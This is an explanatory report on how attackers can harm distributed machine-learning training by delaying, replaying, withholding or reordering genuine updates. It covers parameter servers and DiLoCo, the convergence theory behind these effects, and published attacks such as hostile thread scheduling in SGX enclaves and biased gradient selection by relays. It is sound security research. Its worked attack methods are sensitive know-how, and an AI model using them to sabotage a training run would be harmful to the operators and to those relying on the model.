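# Replay, delay and reordering attacks on asynchronous and low-communication training

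## What is sent during training, and what can an attacker do without altering it?

Distributed training fits one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Each computer works on its own share of the data and sends its results over a network to a central process, which merges them into the model. In the better-known attacks, a participant sends forged results chosen to damage the model. In replay, delay and reordering attacks, the attacker leaves every message as its sender wrote it and changes only when it arrives, how many times it arrives, or which other messages arrive before it. Researchers have measured accidental and simulated delay far more often than they have tested deliberate attacks, so much of the concern is inferred from how the training algorithms work.

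### The training step and the parameter server

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are on the data. The basic method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The computer draws a small random sample of data, calculates the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

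x(k+1) = x(k) − γ · g(x(k))

In this formula, x(k) is version k of the model, g(x(k)) is the gradient at that version on the random sample, and γ is the step size. Late messages cause trouble mostly because a gradient describes the slope at one version of the model and may not point even roughly downhill at another.

Engineers often spread training over many machines with an architecture called the parameter server. *Asynchronous Stochastic Proximal Methods for Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization* (2018), which credits the design to papers from 2012 and 2014, describes a server that holds the current model and workers that pull the model, calculate gradients on it and push the gradients back. For instance, with a sample of 128 data points and 8 workers, each worker takes 16 points and pushes one summed gradient. When the model is too large for one machine, several server machines can each hold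 part of it, as in the version that *Graph Partitioning via Parallel Submodular Approximation to Accelerate Distributed Machine Learning* (2015) uses. Whatever a worker pushes is called an update. It may carry a version label, which is the number of the model version the worker used for its calculation.

### Waiting for every worker, or for none

In synchronous training, the server sends version k of the model to all workers, waits for all of them to answer, averages their gradients and takes one step. All the gradients belong to the same version, so the step is computed as in ordinary SGD with a larger sample. However, the whole system advances at the pace of its slowest machine, as *Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays* (Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues, 2022) points out. Using identical machines does not prevent this, because overheating and network faults still slow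 some of them, according to *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data* (Maranjyan, 2025). That dissertation also notes that most large-scale training remains synchronous despite being slowed this way.

Asynchronous training removes the wait. The server applies each update on arrival and sends the new model back to that one worker, which starts again at once. The other workers are meanwhile still calculating on older versions, and the step becomes

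x(k+1) = x(k) − γ · g(x(k−τ))

where τ is the staleness of the update: the number of server updates made between the model version that the worker used and the moment when the server applies the result. A fresh update has staleness 0. (Mishchenko and colleagues start their count at 1, so their figures run one higher.)

In a hypothetical example, worker A needs 2 seconds to compute a gradient, worker B needs 5 and worker C needs 9. All three start from version 0 at second 0, and messages arrive instantly.

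| Second | Update from | Version the worker used | Server's version on arrival | Staleness | Server's version afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Worker C's update arrives five versions out of date because the worker is slow, not because of an attack. Differences in speed alone can cause much longer delays. Mishchenko and colleagues describe one device that needs a microsecond per gradient beside another that needs a second, so each update from the slow device arrives a million versions late. They add that this need not be a disaster, since 99.9999% of the steps in that run use gradients with no delay.

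### DiLoCo: fewer and heavier messages

Sending a gradient after every step requires very fast links. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, is a method for workers that lack them. A worker in DiLoCo is typically a whole cluster of chips at one site. In the algorithm of Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, each worker copies the shared model and trains it alone for H local steps. It then reports how far its copy has moved. The server averages these movements and treats the average as if it were a single gradient:

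Δ(t) = average over workers of [x(t−1) − xᵢ(t)]

x(t) = OuterOpt(x(t−1), Δ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is worker i's copy after its H steps, and the difference in square brackets is the worker's pseudo-gradient. OuterOpt is the outer optimizer, the rule the server uses to apply the merged result. It is usually SGD with a form of momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into later ones. The workers then copy the new shared model and begin another round.

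In the main experiment of Douillard and colleagues, eight workers trained a 150-million-parameter language model for 128 rounds of 500 local steps each. The model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 15.02. Conventional training, in which the machines exchanged gradients at every step, reached 15.30 with the same amount of computation and 500 times as much communication. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher with 1,000 local steps between exchanges than with 50.

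Under DiLoCo, eight workers send 1,024 pseudo-gradients over the 128 rounds of a run. If the same workers exchanged a gradient at each of the 64,000 steps, they would send 512,000 messages. Each DiLoCo message carries 500 steps of work, so an attacker who can interfere with only a handful of messages can affect a much larger share of the training. These figures are calculated from the published set-up and don't measure how much damage an attacker could do. Douillard and colleagues report that training copes well when workers drop out.

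Such a method suits sites that are far apart because it needs much less bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a simulation of eight data centers in which conventional training needed 198 gigabits per second and the newest variant of DiLoCo needed 0.84. In a real run, Google trained a model of 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can roughly supply. The method also lets an operator combine older and newer chips in one run and use spare capacity wherever it is.

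The original DiLoCo was still synchronous, since the server waited for every worker at the end of each round. The variant that Douillard describes drops this requirement. The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google, 2026), calls the workers learners and the server a syncer. The learners train continuously at their own speeds while the syncer collects pieces of their models in the background, going ahead once a minimum number of learners (a quorum) has reported. An attacker who holds back one worker's message in the synchronous version stalls every worker, and the operators will notice that the run has stopped, whereas the decoupled version continues without the missing worker.

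### Replay, delay, withholding and reordering

Network engineers already have names for most of these attacks. *Security Requirements of Time Protocols in Packet Switched Networks* (Mizrahi, 2014) defines them for the protocols that computers use to set their clocks, where a late message does harm even if its contents are correct. The definitions apply to training with little change, and the example with workers A, B and C can illustrate each.

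In a **delay attack**, the attacker holds back a genuine update and delivers it later. If an attacker holds C's update from second 9 to second 13, the server meanwhile applies two more updates from A and one from B, so C's update arrives with staleness 8 instead of 5. C also sits idle for the four extra seconds, because in the asynchronous loop described above, the server gives a worker a new model only after receiving its result.

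**Withholding** is the extreme case of delay, in which the update never arrives. The server keeps training the model on updates from A and B alone, and the model loses whatever it could learn only from C's data.

**Replay** means delivering again an update that was genuine when its sender first sent it. If the attacker delivers B's first update again just after second 9 and the server accepts it, the server subtracts the same gradient a second time, now with staleness 6. Mizrahi notes that a delayed message reaches the victim once, while a replayed one may reach it repeatedly. SNIA, a storage-industry association, defines replay in its dictionary to include repetition by the originator as well as by someone who intercepted the message.

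**Reordering** means delivering genuine updates in an order the attacker chooses. An attacker who can delay updates can also reorder them, by holding A's update back until B's has arrived. Suppose the attacker holds A's second update, due at second 4, until just after B's arrives at second 5. With plain SGD and a fixed step size, the server has by then subtracted the same three gradients as it would have without the attack, so it has the same model. But B has already begun its next calculation from a version that lacks A's second gradient, so the rest of the run differs. If the server weights updates by their staleness or uses momentum, the order also changes the merged model directly.

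### What a signature proves

The usual protection against forged messages is a digital signature. The sender computes it with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. According to the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, published in 2023 by the US standards institute NIST, signatures are used to detect unauthorized changes to data and to authenticate the signer.

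Suppose worker B signs an update containing "run 12, worker B, version 40" and a gradient. The server verifies it using the message, the signature and B's public key. If anyone has altered a digit of the gradient, the check fails. But these inputs don't include the current time or a count of earlier deliveries, so the check succeeds whether the update first arrives at server version 41 or version 400, and it succeeds again if a second copy follows a minute later.

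Adding the time to the message gives limited protection. Barker (2009), in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness*, warns that a stated signing time gives no assurance about when the signer used the key, unless there is reason to trust that the time is accurate. A timestamp from a trusted third party can provide some assurance, as can a value that the verifier supplies and the signer includes in the message. Even a trustworthy signing time only records when B signed, so an attacker can still hold the message afterwards. NIST (2025) has proposed withdrawing Barker's document because other standards bodies now offer more comprehensive guidance on timestamps.

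The signed version label is more useful than the clock time for training, because nobody on the network can change "40" to "399" without breaking the signature. The server can subtract 40 from its own version number to see how stale the update is. It still needs a rule for handling stale updates, and a record of past messages, such as their sequence numbers, to recognize a second copy. All this assumes that B is honest, since B holds the key and can sign a false label.

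### Who is in a position to do it

An attacker's options depend on their position in the system. The table assumes that workers sign their updates and that the attacker holds only the position named.

| Position | Delay or withhold | Reorder | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network path between sites, without keys | Any update that crosses the link | Yes, by slowing some workers' traffic | Only where neither the connection nor the server rejects repeats |
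| Relay or storage bucket that passes on whole updates | Any update it handles | Yes | Yes, unless the server itself rejects repeats |
| Host that schedules the processes, without access to their keys | Updates from any process it can pause | Yes, by choosing which process runs first | Possibly, by restarting a process from a saved state |
| Worker with valid keys | Its own updates only | Among its own updates only | Its own updates, under a new signature and label if need be |

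The first and last rows follow Mizrahi, who distinguishes attackers with keys from those without. Mizrahi treats attackers with keys as a special case of Byzantine failure, in which a participant may behave in any way. In the same analysis, an attacker on the path without keys can still remove and delay packets but cannot replay them, because common security protocols number their packets and reject repeats. The middle rows are inferences from how relays and schedulers work.

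There is less reason to trust a relay than the table's brief entries suggest. A secure connection's packet numbering protects only that connection, which ends at the relay. The relay then opens a new connection to the server, with a new count, and can send last week's update over it as a normal transmission. If the relay also holds the keys that protect messages on each leg of the route, it can rewrite them too, which is why Mizrahi distinguishes protection renewed at each hop from protection that runs from sender to final receiver. A worker's signature protects the update all the way to the final receiver, so the relay can't rewrite it but can still choose when to send it.

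An attacker on the network path can still do harm when the connection rejects repeated packets. Herzberg and Shulman (2009) studied attackers who interfere with traffic inside IPsec tunnels, a standard form of encrypted link between sites. Their attacks disrupted ordinary data transfers, and one worked even when the tunnel had a large enough replay check. The attacker needed only to duplicate a few packets and speed them up. The attacks targeted the connection rather than a training run, so the result is evidence about how easily an outsider can create delay, not about what the delay would do to a model.

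### Why an attack can pass for congestion

Messages that arrive hours late are routine in a large training run, although they would be suspicious in ordinary computer security. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team models the average time between failures in a system as the average time between interruptions of one chip divided by the number of chips. If each chip fails once a year, a system of 150,000 chips suffers a failure about every three and a half minutes, and one of 2.4 million chips about every 13 seconds. Each failure removes a group of chips for a while. In the team's simulation of the larger system, a single tightly coupled cluster that could keep running with fewer chips after a failure spent 40% of its time on useful work, against 86% for sixteen independent learners. The independent learners do better because the rest carry on when one is late, so an operator can hardly treat lateness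 as an alarm without losing that advantage.

An update that an attacker holds for thirty seconds looks the same to the server as one delayed by a busy link or a restarting machine. Mizrahi lists several patterns that a deliberate delay can follow, including a constant delay and one that changes slowly. The slowly changing delay would look much like the delay on a link whose load rises and falls over the day.

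The similarity is limited to what the server observes. Maranjyan assumes that variations in computing time are "non-adversarial", meaning that they may depend on heat, load or hardware but not on the optimization algorithm. An attacker can violate this assumption by slowing a chosen site or waiting for a particular stage of training. Encryption somewhat limits the attacker's choice of messages, since someone on the network path sees only the sender, size and time of each one, but a relay that can read the updates can select them by content.

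## How much harm can delay alone do to asynchronous SGD?

An attacker who holds back a single genuine gradient for long enough can undo much of the progress that a run makes in the meantime. *The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory* (Alistarh, De Sa and Konstantinov, 2018) proves this for a model with one parameter. In the paper's setting, several threads (parallel streams of computation in one computer) update a model in shared memory, and an adversary decides when each thread runs. The example below replaces the threads with workers and the shared memory with a server.

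### A gradient that arrives 44 steps late

The loss is f(x) = x²/2, which has its minimum at x = 0 and gradient x. Without noise, a fresh update with step size α changes x to x − αx = (1 − α)x. After τ fresh updates from x₀, the model is at (1 − α)^τ · x₀.

Two workers begin by calculating the gradient at x₀. The adversary lets worker 1 send τ updates in a row and holds back worker 2's gradient. That gradient still equals x₀, because worker 2 calculated it before any of the updates. When the server finally applies it, the model moves to

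x(τ+1) = (1 − α)^τ · x₀ − α · x₀ = ((1 − α)^τ − α) · x₀

With α = 0.1 and τ = 44, worker 1 has brought the distance from the optimum down to 0.0097·x₀ when the old gradient arrives and subtracts 0.1·x₀. The model overshoots and ends up 0.090·x₀ away on the other side. After 45 undisturbed steps, the distance would have been 0.0087·x₀. The model is now about as far from the optimum as it would be after 23 undisturbed steps, so the attacker has undone about half the work by delaying one message.

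Other delays give quite different results, as the same formula shows for α = 0.1:

| Delay of the held gradient (τ) | Distance after it arrives | Distance after τ + 1 undisturbed steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.249·x₀ | 0.314·x₀ |
| 22 | 0.0015·x₀ | 0.089·x₀ |
| 28 | 0.048·x₀ | 0.047·x₀ |
| 44 | 0.090·x₀ | 0.0087·x₀ |
| 100 | 0.100·x₀ | 0.00002·x₀ |

A short delay helps the run because the old gradient is larger than a fresh one and still points the right way. A delay of 22 steps cancels the remaining error almost exactly, bringing the run as close as it would otherwise get in 62 steps. Beyond about 28 steps the delay does harm, which levels off at α·x₀. An attacker therefore has to time the delivery carefully or hold the gradient long enough that the exact timing doesn't matter.

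The adversary can repeat the attack as soon as the old gradient has landed. With a very long delay, each cycle of τ + 1 updates only shrinks the distance to a tenth, which 22 undisturbed updates would also achieve. A delay of 440 steps thus makes the run about 20 times slower, and doubling the delay doubles the slowdown. Alistarh and colleagues prove the general result in their Theorem 5.1. For any fixed step size α, an adversary can use a maximum delay τmax of order log(α)/log(1 − α) to make the algorithm converge τmax times slower than it would sequentially. This factor is accurate only up to a constant that depends on α, so a delay of 44 in the example halves the speed rather than dividing it by 44.

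Noise weakens the attack late in a run. If each gradient has a random error with standard deviation σ, an undisturbed run with α = 0.1 keeps fluctuating around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23σ. A push of 0.1·x₀ stands out from these fluctuations only when x₀ is several times larger than σ. An attacker therefore does the most damage by holding gradients from early in training, when the model is still far from the optimum.

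### The attacker's budget of staleness

Three papers from 2021 and 2022 are much more reassuring. They conclude that asynchronous SGD can tolerate a few enormous delays, and that the harm depends on the average delay or just the number of workers.

A short count explains why. In the asynchronous loop, each worker has only one gradient under way at a time. Whenever the server applies an update, the gradients of the other M − 1 workers each become one version older. Over K updates the total staleness cannot exceed (M − 1)·K, so the average cannot exceed M − 1. In the earlier example with workers A, B and C, the six updates had a total staleness of 8, and the ceiling was 12. An attacker on the network can pile staleness onto a few chosen updates, but cannot create more than this budget allows. (Replay escapes the limit, since the extra copies don't occupy a worker.)

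Earlier theory used the worst delay. Cohen, Daniely and colleagues (2021), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Optimization Robust to Arbitrary Delays*, compare their result with a bound from 2020 by Stich and Karimireddy. Both concern the number of steps that the server needs to find a version of the model where the gradient's length is at most ε. With constant factors left out, the bounds are:

- Stich and Karimireddy: σ²/ε⁴ + τmax/ε²
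- Cohen and colleagues: σ²/ε⁴ + τavg/ε²

The term with σ², the variance of the gradient noise, accounts for averaging out that noise and does not depend on delay. The other term depends on the maximum delay τmax in the older bound and on the average delay τavg in the newer one.

Cohen and colleagues get this result by changing the algorithm. In their method, Picky SGD, the server measures how far the model has moved since the version on which the worker calculated its gradient. If the distance is at most ε/(2β), where β limits how fast the gradient can change as the model moves, the server applies the gradient at full strength. Otherwise it ignores the gradient. The server tests distance because nearby versions have nearly the same gradient, however many versions lie between them. It can't reject gradients forever, because the model doesn't move while it does, and the next gradient calculated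 on the current version passes the test. Since at most half of all gradients can have a delay of twice the average or more, the paper derives that the server accepts at least one gradient in 4(τavg + 1), which is one in 44 for an average delay of 10.

Mishchenko and colleagues keep the ordinary algorithm and change the proof. They compare the real model with an imaginary one that applies each gradient as soon as a worker begins to calculate it. With M workers, the two differ only by the gradients still being calculated, of which there are at most M − 1. Holding one of these for another thousand steps doesn't increase their number. If gradients have a maximum size, the gap between the two models therefore has a limit that does not depend on delay, and a constant step size is enough. If gradients can be arbitrarily large, they reduce the step size for late ones roughly in proportion to 1/τ,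 where τ is the delay. The delay term in their error bound after K updates is then M/K, compared with τ/K in older analyses.

*Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD for Distributed and Federated Learning* (Koloskova et al., 2022) brings the two approaches together. Its delay term grows with √(τmax · τavg) for a constant step size and with τavg for a delay-dependent one. In the earlier example of a microsecond device beside a one-second device, the maximum delay τmax is a million and the average delay τavg is about 1. The delay term is then proportional to 1,000,000 in the oldest analysis, about 1,000 with a constant step size, and about 1 with a delay-dependent step size.

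Experiments with simulated delays agree with the theory. Cohen and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using ordinary asynchronous SGD and Picky SGD. They drew delays for 10 or 75 simulated workers from random distributions and tuned each algorithm separately for each schedule. With 10 workers and fairly even delays, ordinary SGD needed 350 passes over the data to reach 99% accuracy, and Picky SGD needed 344. With 75 workers and the most uneven delays, the figures were 466 and 288, and ordinary SGD worked only with a step size a quarter of the one Picky SGD could use. The delays were not chosen to do damage, so these experiments test robustness to slow machines, not to an attacker.

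### Why both results can be true

The adversary in the one-number example stays within the budget and never looks at a gradient's contents, so the guarantees cover it. But the guarantees require smaller steps and are weaker than one might expect.

Alistarh and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the damage. For well-behaved convex losses, the slowdown is at most of order √(τmax · n) with n threads, even against an adversary who sees every random choice. Their proof uses a count like the one above, based on the fact that a thread can't be very late twice within a short stretch. It requires a step size small enough for the expected delay, and at such a step size the adversary of Theorem 5.1 would need a delay longer than τmax to do harm. In the example, reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the delay needed for harm from about 28 steps to more than 500, and it limits the final push to 0.01·x₀.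 However, the smaller step size slows training even when nobody attacks, and removing 99% of the error then takes 459 steps instead of 44.

The guarantees also concern a different quantity from the lower bound. Mishchenko and colleagues bound the loss of the average of all versions in the convex case with limited gradients, while Cohen and colleagues show that, with probability at least one half, some version along the way is good. Neither result covers the last version, which is the one the adversary spoils. In the example with a delay of 44, the average of the 45 versions is 0.196·x₀ with the attack and 0.198·x₀ without it, so the attack does no harm by that measure. An operator who saves the model regularly and tests each copy would keep the good version from step 44, but one who takes only the final model would end up with the spoiled version.

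The theory gives only a weak guarantee for 45 updates. The constant step size that Mishchenko and colleagues prescribe for two workers and 45 updates would be about 0.105 in this example, close to the one used in the attacked run. Their bound then allows a loss of 0.63·x₀², more than the starting loss of 0.5·x₀². For 10,000 updates the prescribed step size falls to 0.007, so a single held gradient can move the model by no more than 0.7% of x₀.

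The full algorithm from Alistarh and colleagues runs in epochs, halving the step size each time, and applies a gradient only in the epoch in which a thread calculated it. Without this restriction, an old gradient could push the model back out of the region it had already reached.

### What each step-size rule does with the late gradient

The one-number example allows a direct comparison of several ways the operator can handle a late update. In each row, worker 1 makes 44 fresh updates, and then worker 2's gradient arrives with a delay of 44. The undisturbed result is 0.0087·x₀.

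| Rule | Step size for the late gradient | Distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Use 0.1 for every update | 0.1 | 0.090·x₀ |
| Divide every step size by the maximum delay | 0.0023 | 0.90·x₀ |
| Divide only a late update's step size by its own delay | 0.0023 | 0.0074·x₀ |
| Discard late gradients | 0 | 0.0097·x₀ |

Dividing every step by the maximum delay is safe but nearly stops the training. An attacker who causes one extreme delay, or persuades the operator to expect one, can therefore cause most of that slowdown without doing anything more. The delay-dependent rule removes the harm and barely slows training, since it doesn't shrink the steps for the 44 punctual updates. Picky SGD would discard worker 2's gradient unless the operator had set a very loose accuracy target, because the model has moved by 0.99·x₀ since worker 2 began.

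Alistarh and colleagues write that their lower bound also applies to methods that check an update's staleness and adjust, but their stated theorem assumes a fixed step size. The adversary's strategy fails against a rule that divides the step size by the delay, though another strategy might succeed. Mishchenko and colleagues tried this rule on a small least-squares problem with random data. Ordinary asynchronous SGD was slightly better than synchronous training but unstable, while asynchronous SGD with delay-dependent steps was both fast and stable.

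### When the attacker can read the gradients

Cohen and colleagues describe the delays in their model as "entirely arbitrary, possibly chosen by an adversary". But they also assume that the delays are independent of the randomness in the gradients, which matters a great deal for security. In a footnote, they compare this to an adversary who fixes the whole sequence of delays in advance. Mishchenko and colleagues make the same assumption when their step sizes depend on the delay.

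The proofs need it because a random gradient is right only on average. If the server gives some gradients less weight, the average stays right as long as the weights don't depend on the gradients' contents. An attacker who can read the contents can make the weights depend on them. Suppose that at the current version half of the data samples give a gradient of +3 and the other half −1. The average is +1, so the server should lower x. A relay holds each +3 until it is past the server's staleness limit and lets each −1 through. The gradients the server applies now average −1, so it raises x, although every update it applied was genuine and recent. With 16 workers and a limit of 10 versions, the budget allows this, since the relay would need to hold only about four gradients at a time. A rule that gives late gradients less weight allows a weaker version of the same attack.

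The rules therefore protect against different attackers. If the step size is constant and no gradients are discarded, each +3 is eventually applied at full weight, and the attacker can only change when it arrives. Mishchenko and colleagues don't state the independence assumption for their results with bounded gradients and constant steps, and their argument appears to hold even if the attacker can read everything. Unlike delay-dependent steps, a constant step size doesn't protect against a very large old gradient. Some attacks go beyond delay and choose the whole order of updates to bias the model.

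An attacker who sees only each update's sender and time has less information. If all workers draw from the same data and every gradient takes equally long to calculate, the attacker can't infer anything about the contents from the sender or time, so the independence assumption holds even if the attacker reacts to events during the run. That assumption can fail in ordinary language-model training, because long texts take longer to process. Mishchenko and colleagues mention variable-length inputs as a case where delay and data are related. Someone watching encrypted traffic could guess from a worker's response time that it had a batch of long documents, and delay that update further. Encryption combined with batches that require equal amounts of computation would remove this clue.

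When workers hold different data, an update depends on which worker sent it. Mishchenko and colleagues find that this adds an error of ζ², where ζ bounds how far any one worker's average gradient can differ from the overall one. More training does not reduce this error. They also describe an extreme case in which only one worker has useful data and its updates hardly ever arrive, so no guarantee is possible for ordinary asynchronous SGD. Koloskova and colleagues avoid the additional error by assigning each new calculation to a random worker. Their method requires a further assumption about the pattern of delays, and it gives slow workers as much work as fast ones.

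### Discarding gradients past a threshold

All these bounds are measured in updates, not seconds. If an attacker delays every message by an hour, each update's staleness stays the same, but the run takes far longer. Other papers analyze how many seconds training needs when some workers are slow.

*Ringmaster ASGD* (Maranjyan, Tyurin and Richtárik, 2025) adds one test to asynchronous SGD. The server applies a gradient only if its staleness is below a threshold R. Otherwise, the server ignores the gradient and the worker starts again from the current version of the model. A second variant interrupts a calculation as soon as it becomes too old, so the worker doesn't finish a gradient that the server would ignore. With R = 1, the server accepts only fresh gradients and the method becomes ordinary SGD. In the one-number example, a threshold of 28 would block every harmful delay and allow every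 helpful one, but the right threshold depends on the step size and the shape of the loss.

Their main claim is that this simple rule is as fast as any method of its kind can be. Suppose the operator knows a maximum time per gradient for each worker. Tyurin and Richtárik had shown in 2023 that the number of seconds needed in the worst case is, up to a constant factor,

the minimum over m of H(m) · (LΔ/ε² + σ²LΔ/(m · ε⁴))

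Here H(m) is the harmonic mean of the seconds per gradient for the m fastest workers. L limits how fast the gradient changes, Δ is the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss, and ε is the target length of the gradient. Ringmaster ASGD matches this bound. The best earlier guarantees for asynchronous SGD have the same form, but with all n workers in place of the best m.

Suppose LΔ/ε² is 1,000, σ²/ε² is 4, and eight workers each need one second per gradient. Leaving out the constant factor, the formula gives 1,500 seconds. An attacker then delays four of the workers so that each of their gradients takes 100 seconds. The guarantee for all eight workers rises to 2,970 seconds, but the optimal one rises only to 2,000, the same as if the four slow workers were absent. Delaying them further, even forever, does not raise the optimal guarantee above 2,000. The gap can be much wider with more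 workers. If worker i takes √i seconds, part of the older guarantee gets worse in proportion to √n as the operator adds machines, while the optimal guarantee never gets worse.

An operator could get the same guarantee by choosing the best m workers at the start and ignoring the others. Maranjyan and colleagues call this method naive because speeds change, and the chosen workers may later become the slowest. An attacker could cause this by leaving a site alone during the selection and delaying it afterwards. Ringmaster ASGD uses a delay threshold instead of a fixed list of workers, and Maranjyan and colleagues prove that it stays optimal when computing times vary arbitrarily. Rennala SGD, an older method that is also optimal, discards every gradient that was not computed on the current version of the model and updates only after collecting a full batch of fresh ones. This rule is stricter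 than a delay threshold, so an attacker can waste a gradient by holding it only until the next model update.

The optimality concerns only wall-clock training time, and an attacker can still exploit the threshold. An attacker who knows R can hold a gradient until just before the limit, or until just after it to exclude a site. The basic threshold method also assumes that all workers draw from the same data. For sites with different data, Maranjyan's dissertation presents Ringleader ASGD, in which the server coordinates its updates through a table of the workers' gradients and discards no work. Its tests used small networks on standard image datasets, with 100 simulated workers and random delays.

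A dishonest worker can cause delays without touching anyone else's messages. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, call this a flooding attack. One participant sends an overwhelming number of updates, and each one the server applies makes every honest gradient in progress one version older. If the attacker sends 1,000 updates between two arrivals from honest workers, every honest gradient is at least 1,000 versions late. The average delay over the run stays small because the attacker's own updates are fresh. A server that reduces the step size for delayed gradients would then give the honest workers almost no weight, and one that uses a delay threshold would discard their gradients. Otsuka and colleagues point out that earlier theory on asynchronous training with malicious workers avoided this problem by assuming a known limit on most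 delays or on the malicious share of updates.

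## Can an attacker steer a model by choosing the order of updates?

An attacker can push a model towards a chosen answer by timing alone, but in the experiments where this worked, the attacker also knew something about the data behind each update. Most of the evidence comes from two papers. In *Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020), the attacker chose when the threads of an asynchronous training program ran. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021), the attacker chose the order in which a program received its training data.

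### Two steps in two orders

Suppose a model has one parameter x and the training data form two batches (a batch is the small sample of data behind one gradient). Batch A has the loss x²/2, which is lowest at 0, and batch B has the loss (x − 10)²/2, which is lowest at 10. The gradients are x and x − 10. With a step size of 0.5 and a start at x = 4, ordinary SGD gives:

- A then B: 4 → 2 → 6
- B then A: 4 → 7 → 3.5

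The best value for both batches together is 5, and each order leaves the model on the side of the batch that came last.

If workers A and B have already calculated their gradients at x = 4, getting 4 and −6, the server reaches 5 whichever update it applies first. The order still affects the next round, because each worker receives a new model as soon as its update arrives. If A's update comes first, worker A restarts from 2 and worker B from 5, and their next gradients take the model from 5 to 6.5. If B's comes first, worker B restarts from 7 and worker A from 5, and the model goes from 5 to 4.

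In both cases the two orders end 2.5 apart, which is 10γ² for step size γ. With a step size of 0.05 the gap would be only 0.025. Shumailov and colleagues use a general formula for N steps of ordinary SGD with the same pattern:

x(N+1) = x(1) − γ · Σⱼ gⱼ + γ² · Σⱼ Σₖ﹤ⱼ Hⱼgₖ + smaller terms

Here gⱼ is the gradient of batch j at the starting point and Hⱼ is its curvature, the rate at which that gradient changes as the parameters change. The sum multiplied by γ is the same in any order, but the sum multiplied by γ² depends on the order because it pairs each batch with the batches before it. For A then B, the formula gives 4 + 1 + 0.25 · 4 = 6, as above.

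SGD theory usually treats the order as harmless because it assumes that every batch is equally likely to come next, whatever it contains. The relay that held back every gradient of +3 broke that assumption. An appendix to *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* shows that when someone selects the batches, a standard error bound gains a term for the gap between the average selected gradient and the true one. A smaller step size or a longer run shrinks the other terms but need not shrink this one.

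### A hostile scheduler around a protected program

In *Game of Threads*, a customer trains a model on a rented cloud computer but does not trust its operator. The customer runs the training inside an enclave, a region of memory that the processor shields from all other software, including the operating system. Intel's version is called SGX. A cryptographic check shows the customer that the right program started on the right data, and the operator cannot then alter the model or swap the training images.

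The operating system still decides when each thread in the enclave runs. Pausing a thread only slows most programs down, but in asynchronous training it also changes the result. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues believe theirs is the first example of a class of programs that lose their integrity inside such an enclave despite having no bugs.

They designed three attacks.

**Lowering accuracy with an old step size.** Training programs commonly reduce the step size as the model improves. In the program under attack, it starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.01 after 150 passes over the data and to 0.001 after 250. Each thread keeps its own copy of the step size. The attacker pauses one thread before the first reduction and resumes it at the end of training. That thread still uses 0.1, so it takes a step at 100 times the current size, which moves the model away from the low-loss point it had reached and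 lowers its accuracy.

**Favoring a label with an old step size.** The attacker waits until the thread has drawn a batch with unusually many examples of one label, then pauses the thread. When the thread wakes, it reads the current model, computes a gradient on that batch and applies it at the old step size. A check on the model version would not catch this update, because only the step size is old.

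**Using many old gradients at the normal step size.** This attack works after the last reduction in step size. The attacker collects many threads whose batches are all lopsided towards the same label, lets them read the same version of the model, and then lets them apply their gradients one after another. The attack needs lopsided batches. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues found that even many ordinary stale updates did not noticeably change a finished model's accuracy, probably because such updates point in different directions and cancel out.

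Lopsided batches arise by chance. The test data had ten equally common labels, so each label makes up 10% of a batch on average. With batches of 64 images, the attacker can expect 200 passes over the data to produce one or two batches in which at least 30% of the images have a chosen label. To recognize these batches, the attacker needs to know which images a thread has drawn. The PyTorch example program that the researchers attacked uses a fixed, public random seed, so anyone can calculate every batch in advance. If the seed is secret, the operating system can mark the memory pages that hold images of the chosen label as missing and count how often the thread tries to access them. This method requires the labels to be public, but the order in which the program draws the images can be secret.

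### How far the model moved

The researchers tested the attacks on ResNet-18, an image classifier, with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Without an attack, its accuracy was above 90%. The simple attack with an old step size could reduce a finished model's accuracy to that of an untrained one, but it usually needed several malicious updates, and fewer for a smaller network.

The attack that favors a label was scored by how often the model gave the chosen label on test images, which is normally about 10% of the time. The figures below are averages of ten runs for each of three labels.

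| Batch size | Share of the chosen label in the batch | Attacking threads | How often the model gave the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 20% | 4 | 11%, 17%, 17% |
| 64 | 30% | 2 | 33%, 26%, 37% |
| 32 | 40% | 1 | 23%, 37%, 36% |

These are the combinations an attacker could expect to find by chance. Large batches are rarely very lopsided, which explains the weak result in the top row. Batches with more than half their images from one label had unpredictable effects, so the attacker's control is fairly crude.

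The attack with many old gradients also lowered accuracy and biased the model toward the chosen label, but it needed many more threads because each update was small. The experiments used up to 1,000 threads, though fewer were enough when the batches were more lopsided. Few training runs have that many workers for an attacker to hold back at once.

All these results have two limits. First, a model recovers if training continues after the attack, so the attacker has to deliver the malicious updates just before the end, which the operating system can arrange by killing the attacking thread straight after its last update. Second, the researchers tested the two halves of the attack separately. A small program in a real SGX enclave confirmed that the operating system could spot a lopsided batch and pause the right thread, but it did not calculate gradients. The accuracy figures come from ordinary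 PyTorch runs in which the researchers loaded a finished model and applied the malicious updates directly.

### Defences against a hostile scheduler

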